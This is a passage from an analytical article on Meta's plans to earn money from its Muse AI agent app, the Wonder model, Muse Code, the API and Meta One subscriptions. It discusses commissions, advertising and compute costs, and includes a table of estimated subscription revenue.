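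He gave a different reason for selling the API and Muse Code. In 东方财富网's translation, he called training a large fixed cost and said that once Meta has a strong model, it should sell as much high-margin use of it as it can. Training costs the same however many requests the model answers, so each request sold for more than its running cost helps pay for the training. Meta has set up a platform for business customers, led by CJ Desai, to make these sales. On its July call, Meta (2026) had also raised the possibility of selling computing power directly.

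The argument depends on Meta having spare computing capacity, because a chip serving an API customer can't rank advertisements or run someone's Muse agent at the same time. Zuckerberg presented the choice of uses as a strength, since Meta can move capacity to whichever product needs it. But he also said that Muse takes a great deal of computing for now, and the page's summary of the call links that demand to the app's limited geographical release.

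Zuckerberg gave no revenue target for any of the tiers and said their growth was hard to predict. The same summary suggests that AI products might start to add revenue in 2027 and that large-scale sales would take longer.

Meta's October announcement did not give a date for Wonder's arrival in the Muse app. On the call, Zuckerberg said that Wonder had further improved the quality of Muse's answers, how much people used it and how many kept using it. The translation is AI-assisted, so the exact wording is uncertain. If it is right, at least some of the app's users had Wonder by 21 October, nine days after the release.

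### Meta One

Meta also sells Meta One, a family of paid plans for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the Meta AI assistant. These plans don't sell Wonder, but they could bring in more money than the Muse plans. Meta announced tests in May 2026 at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, and by September prices ranged from $2.99 to $499.

No Meta One plan appears to include Wonder. In October Meta listed the Muse app, Muse Code and the API as the ways to get the model, but not Meta One. Meta One's $19.99 test price is within a cent of the price of the Muse app's Power plan, so customers could confuse the two and buy the wrong one.

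Meta One's advantage is the number of people Meta can offer it to. Meta's apps averaged 3.64 billion daily users in September. If 1% of them paid $2.99 a month, Meta would collect about $1.3 billion a year. This illustrates how a cheap plan for an app people already use can earn more than an expensive plan for a new one, although many of those users live in countries where Meta would probably have to charge less.

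If Meta's other revenue jumps in future results, the cause could be Meta One, WhatsApp messages, Muse or the API, and outsiders won't be able to tell which unless Meta reports them separately.

### Advertising and commissions in the Muse app

The Muse app carried no advertising when it opened in September, and Wang said Meta was exploring commerce. Six weeks later, on 23 October, the day the app reached Japan, Wang told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Muse had no ads and that there were no plans to add them, according to 李.

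Meta had moved from exploring commerce to planning it. Wang and Zuckerberg both now said that Meta would take a commission on purchases, but the company hadn't announced the rate, the starting date or which merchants would pay.

The commercial case rests on early shopping figures. Zuckerberg told analysts that shopping was the app's most common use and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). First-week purchases were so large that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits. According to the Chinese summary of the call, the average includes travel, so a few flights could account for much of it.

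Some observers had expected Meta to take this approach. In *Meta free-agent economics*, Neely (2026), a technology adviser in Sydney, predicted in September that Meta would keep Muse free and earn from sponsored recommendations, preferred merchants and a percentage of each transaction. Neely argued that an agent is worth more to advertisers than a social feed because it reveals what people are about to buy, whereas a feed records what they looked at.

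He was right about the percentage but wrong about charging, since Meta already sold the $20 and $100 plans when he wrote. Wang's answer to Nikkei seems to rule out sponsored recommendations, but advertisements and commissions are harder to tell apart in an agent than on a web page. If one shop pays Meta a 5% commission and another pays nothing, Meta gains when the agent picks the first, even though no ad appears. The user may never see the second shop, because the agent does the browsing.

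There is no evidence that Meta ranks sellers this way. But it will need some rule for choosing between a seller that pays and one that doesn't, and a person spending $200 would want to know that rule.

Merchants have reasons to hesitate. A fee makes sense for a sale they wouldn't otherwise have made, but not for one to a regular customer who has started shopping through Muse. Some will also dislike losing direct contact with customers. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a customer's agent deals securely with a business's agent. Li told analysts that adoption "will likely be uneven".

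### An estimate of subscription revenue

Meta hasn't published a count of paying subscribers. The nearest figure comes from Zuckerberg, who said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports this figure as the number of accounts.

If 5% of those people subscribed at $20 a month, 500,000 subscribers would each pay $240 a year, for a total of $120 million. The 5% and the choice of plan are both assumptions, so the table varies them.

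| Share of 10 million who pay | All on Power at $16 | All on Power at $20 | One in ten on Maximum at $100, the rest at $20 | One in four on Maximum at $100, the rest at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $19 million | $24 million | $34 million | $48 million |
| 5% | $96 million | $120 million | $168 million | $240 million |
| 10% | $192 million | $240 million | $336 million | $480 million |

The $20 and $100 prices apply only to subscriptions bought on an iPhone. On the web, the same plans cost $16 and $80, or 20% less, according to *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The difference presumably reflects Apple's commission on in-app purchases, in which case Meta keeps about as much from a web subscriber as from an iPhone subscriber who pays more.

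Heavier users have a large effect on total revenue. Moving a quarter of subscribers from Power to Maximum doubles it, as would doubling the number of subscribers.

Even the largest figure in the table is small beside Meta's advertising revenue, which is about $252 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. $120 million is about 0.05% of that, and $480 million, the table's largest figure, is about 0.2%. To reach 1% of advertising revenue at $20 a month, the app would need 10.5 million subscribers, more people than Zuckerberg said had set it up.

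Even $120 million may be too high, because people who have set up an agent don't necessarily use it. About a quarter of them, or 2.5 million, use Muse on a given day. If nearly all subscribers are daily users, 500,000 subscribers would mean that one in five daily users pays, which seems high for an app whose free tier Wang considers enough for most people. If 5% of daily users paid instead, the app would bring in $30 million a year.

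Growth in the number of users could change the result more than any of these assumptions. Zuckerberg said Meta was building enough computing capacity to serve more than a billion people. If Meta had a billion users and 5% of them paid $20 a month, subscriptions would bring in $12 billion a year, nearly 5% of current advertising revenue. But 5% may be too high, because the first 10 million users live in two rich countries and are probably keener than the next 990 million will be.

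Modest commissions on purchases made through the agent could earn Meta about as much as subscriptions, without users having to pay for an app. More than a quarter of Muse users do something related to shopping, according to the translated call. If 2.5 million people each spent $200 a month through the agent, their purchases would total $6 billion a year. Meta would earn $120 million from a 2% fee, or $300 million from a 5% fee. Meta has not released the number of purchases or the fee, and some of the people who use Muse for shopping only compare prices.

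Even less evidence is available for the other two products. Muse Code would need 200,000 subscribers on its $50 plan to bring in $120 million a year. For the API, the only public measure of Wonder's sales so far is OpenRouter's total of 103 billion tokens in mid-October. At Wonder's list prices, those tokens would cost between $21,000, if all were cached input, and $2.1 million, if all were output. Agents mostly reread text they have already processed, so the true figure is probably towards the lower end. OpenRouter is only one reseller, and its total excludes customers who buy directly from Meta.

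### What Meta gets from selling access

Given these sums, the app's plans seem unlikely to be an important business in their own right for at least the next year or two. They look more like a way to help cover the cost of running the app, which is how Wang described them at launch. Zuckerberg also gave computing costs as part of the reason for starting to earn money sooner than usual.

If 5% of accounts pay $20 a month, Meta receives an average of $1 a month across all accounts to put toward its costs. The input for the 50-call errand from the first section would cost $0.56 on Spark at API prices with perfect caching, so $1 covers fewer than two such errands a month. Meta's own cost is presumably below its list price, but it also has to run a virtual machine for every user.

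Heavy subscribers' fees may not cover the cost of serving them. 钛媒体 gives the weekly allowances that Meta left out of its launch posts, which are 500 million tokens on Power and 3 billion on Maximum. Maximum is slightly better value, with six times the usage for five times the price. A Power subscriber who used the whole allowance would use almost 2.2 billion tokens a month and pay less than one cent per million. The lowest price Meta charges developers for standard Spark is 15 cents per million, for cached input. At that rate, the same tokens would cost $325.

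Few people will use anything like the full allowance, and Meta may have changed the limits since adding Wonder.

Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse's computing should become more than ten times as efficient within a year, and that the app could be very profitable within several years. If the cost of serving a user fell from $30 a month to $3, a $20 subscription would go from losing $10 a month to earning $17. The efficiency gain is only a forecast, and the lower cost per user assumes that people won't give a better agent ten times as much to do.

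The API and Muse Code look more like a new line of business. Zuckerberg described them as high-margin sales, and businesses are used to paying for software. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher than Wonder and costs less, so Meta may have to cut Wonder's price to win customers who aren't already committed to it. That would reduce the margin that makes the business attractive. Meta is developing a smaller model that is as capable as Wonder, which would let it charge less without losing money on each request.

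Zuckerberg said that Meta earns several hundred dollars a year from each American user of its existing apps, and that he expects Muse to earn more per user over time because of shopping. A Power subscriber pays $240 a year on an iPhone and $192 on the web. If only one in 20 people who set up the app subscribes, subscriptions would average $12 a year per user, so nearly all the revenue Zuckerberg expects would have to come from other sources.

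Muse could increase Meta's advertising revenue even if the Muse app never carries ads. According to the translated call, users can connect Muse to Meta's other apps to make the content and ads there more personal. An agent that knows someone is planning a kitchen renovation could make the ads on their Instagram feed much more valuable. An increase of about 0.05% in advertising revenue would bring Meta as much as 500,000 Power subscribers would.

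A free tier makes sense on this reading because each extra user adds to the shopping and advertising, and a subscription fee would keep most of those users out. So far, the evidence for this reading is mostly Zuckerberg's expectations. Meta has published figures on how often people open Muse and what they spend, but none showing that Muse users are becoming more valuable to advertisers.

Meta has better evidence that AI in general helps its advertising. Li said time spent per user on Instagram had grown by more than 10% in a year, and credited improvements in the systems that choose what people see. Zuckerberg said Meta was testing Wonder to improve its recommendation and advertising systems automatically. Wonder might also save Meta money, since Li listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the reasons for its rising expenses. These benefits would not depend on anyone outside Meta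 paying for the model.
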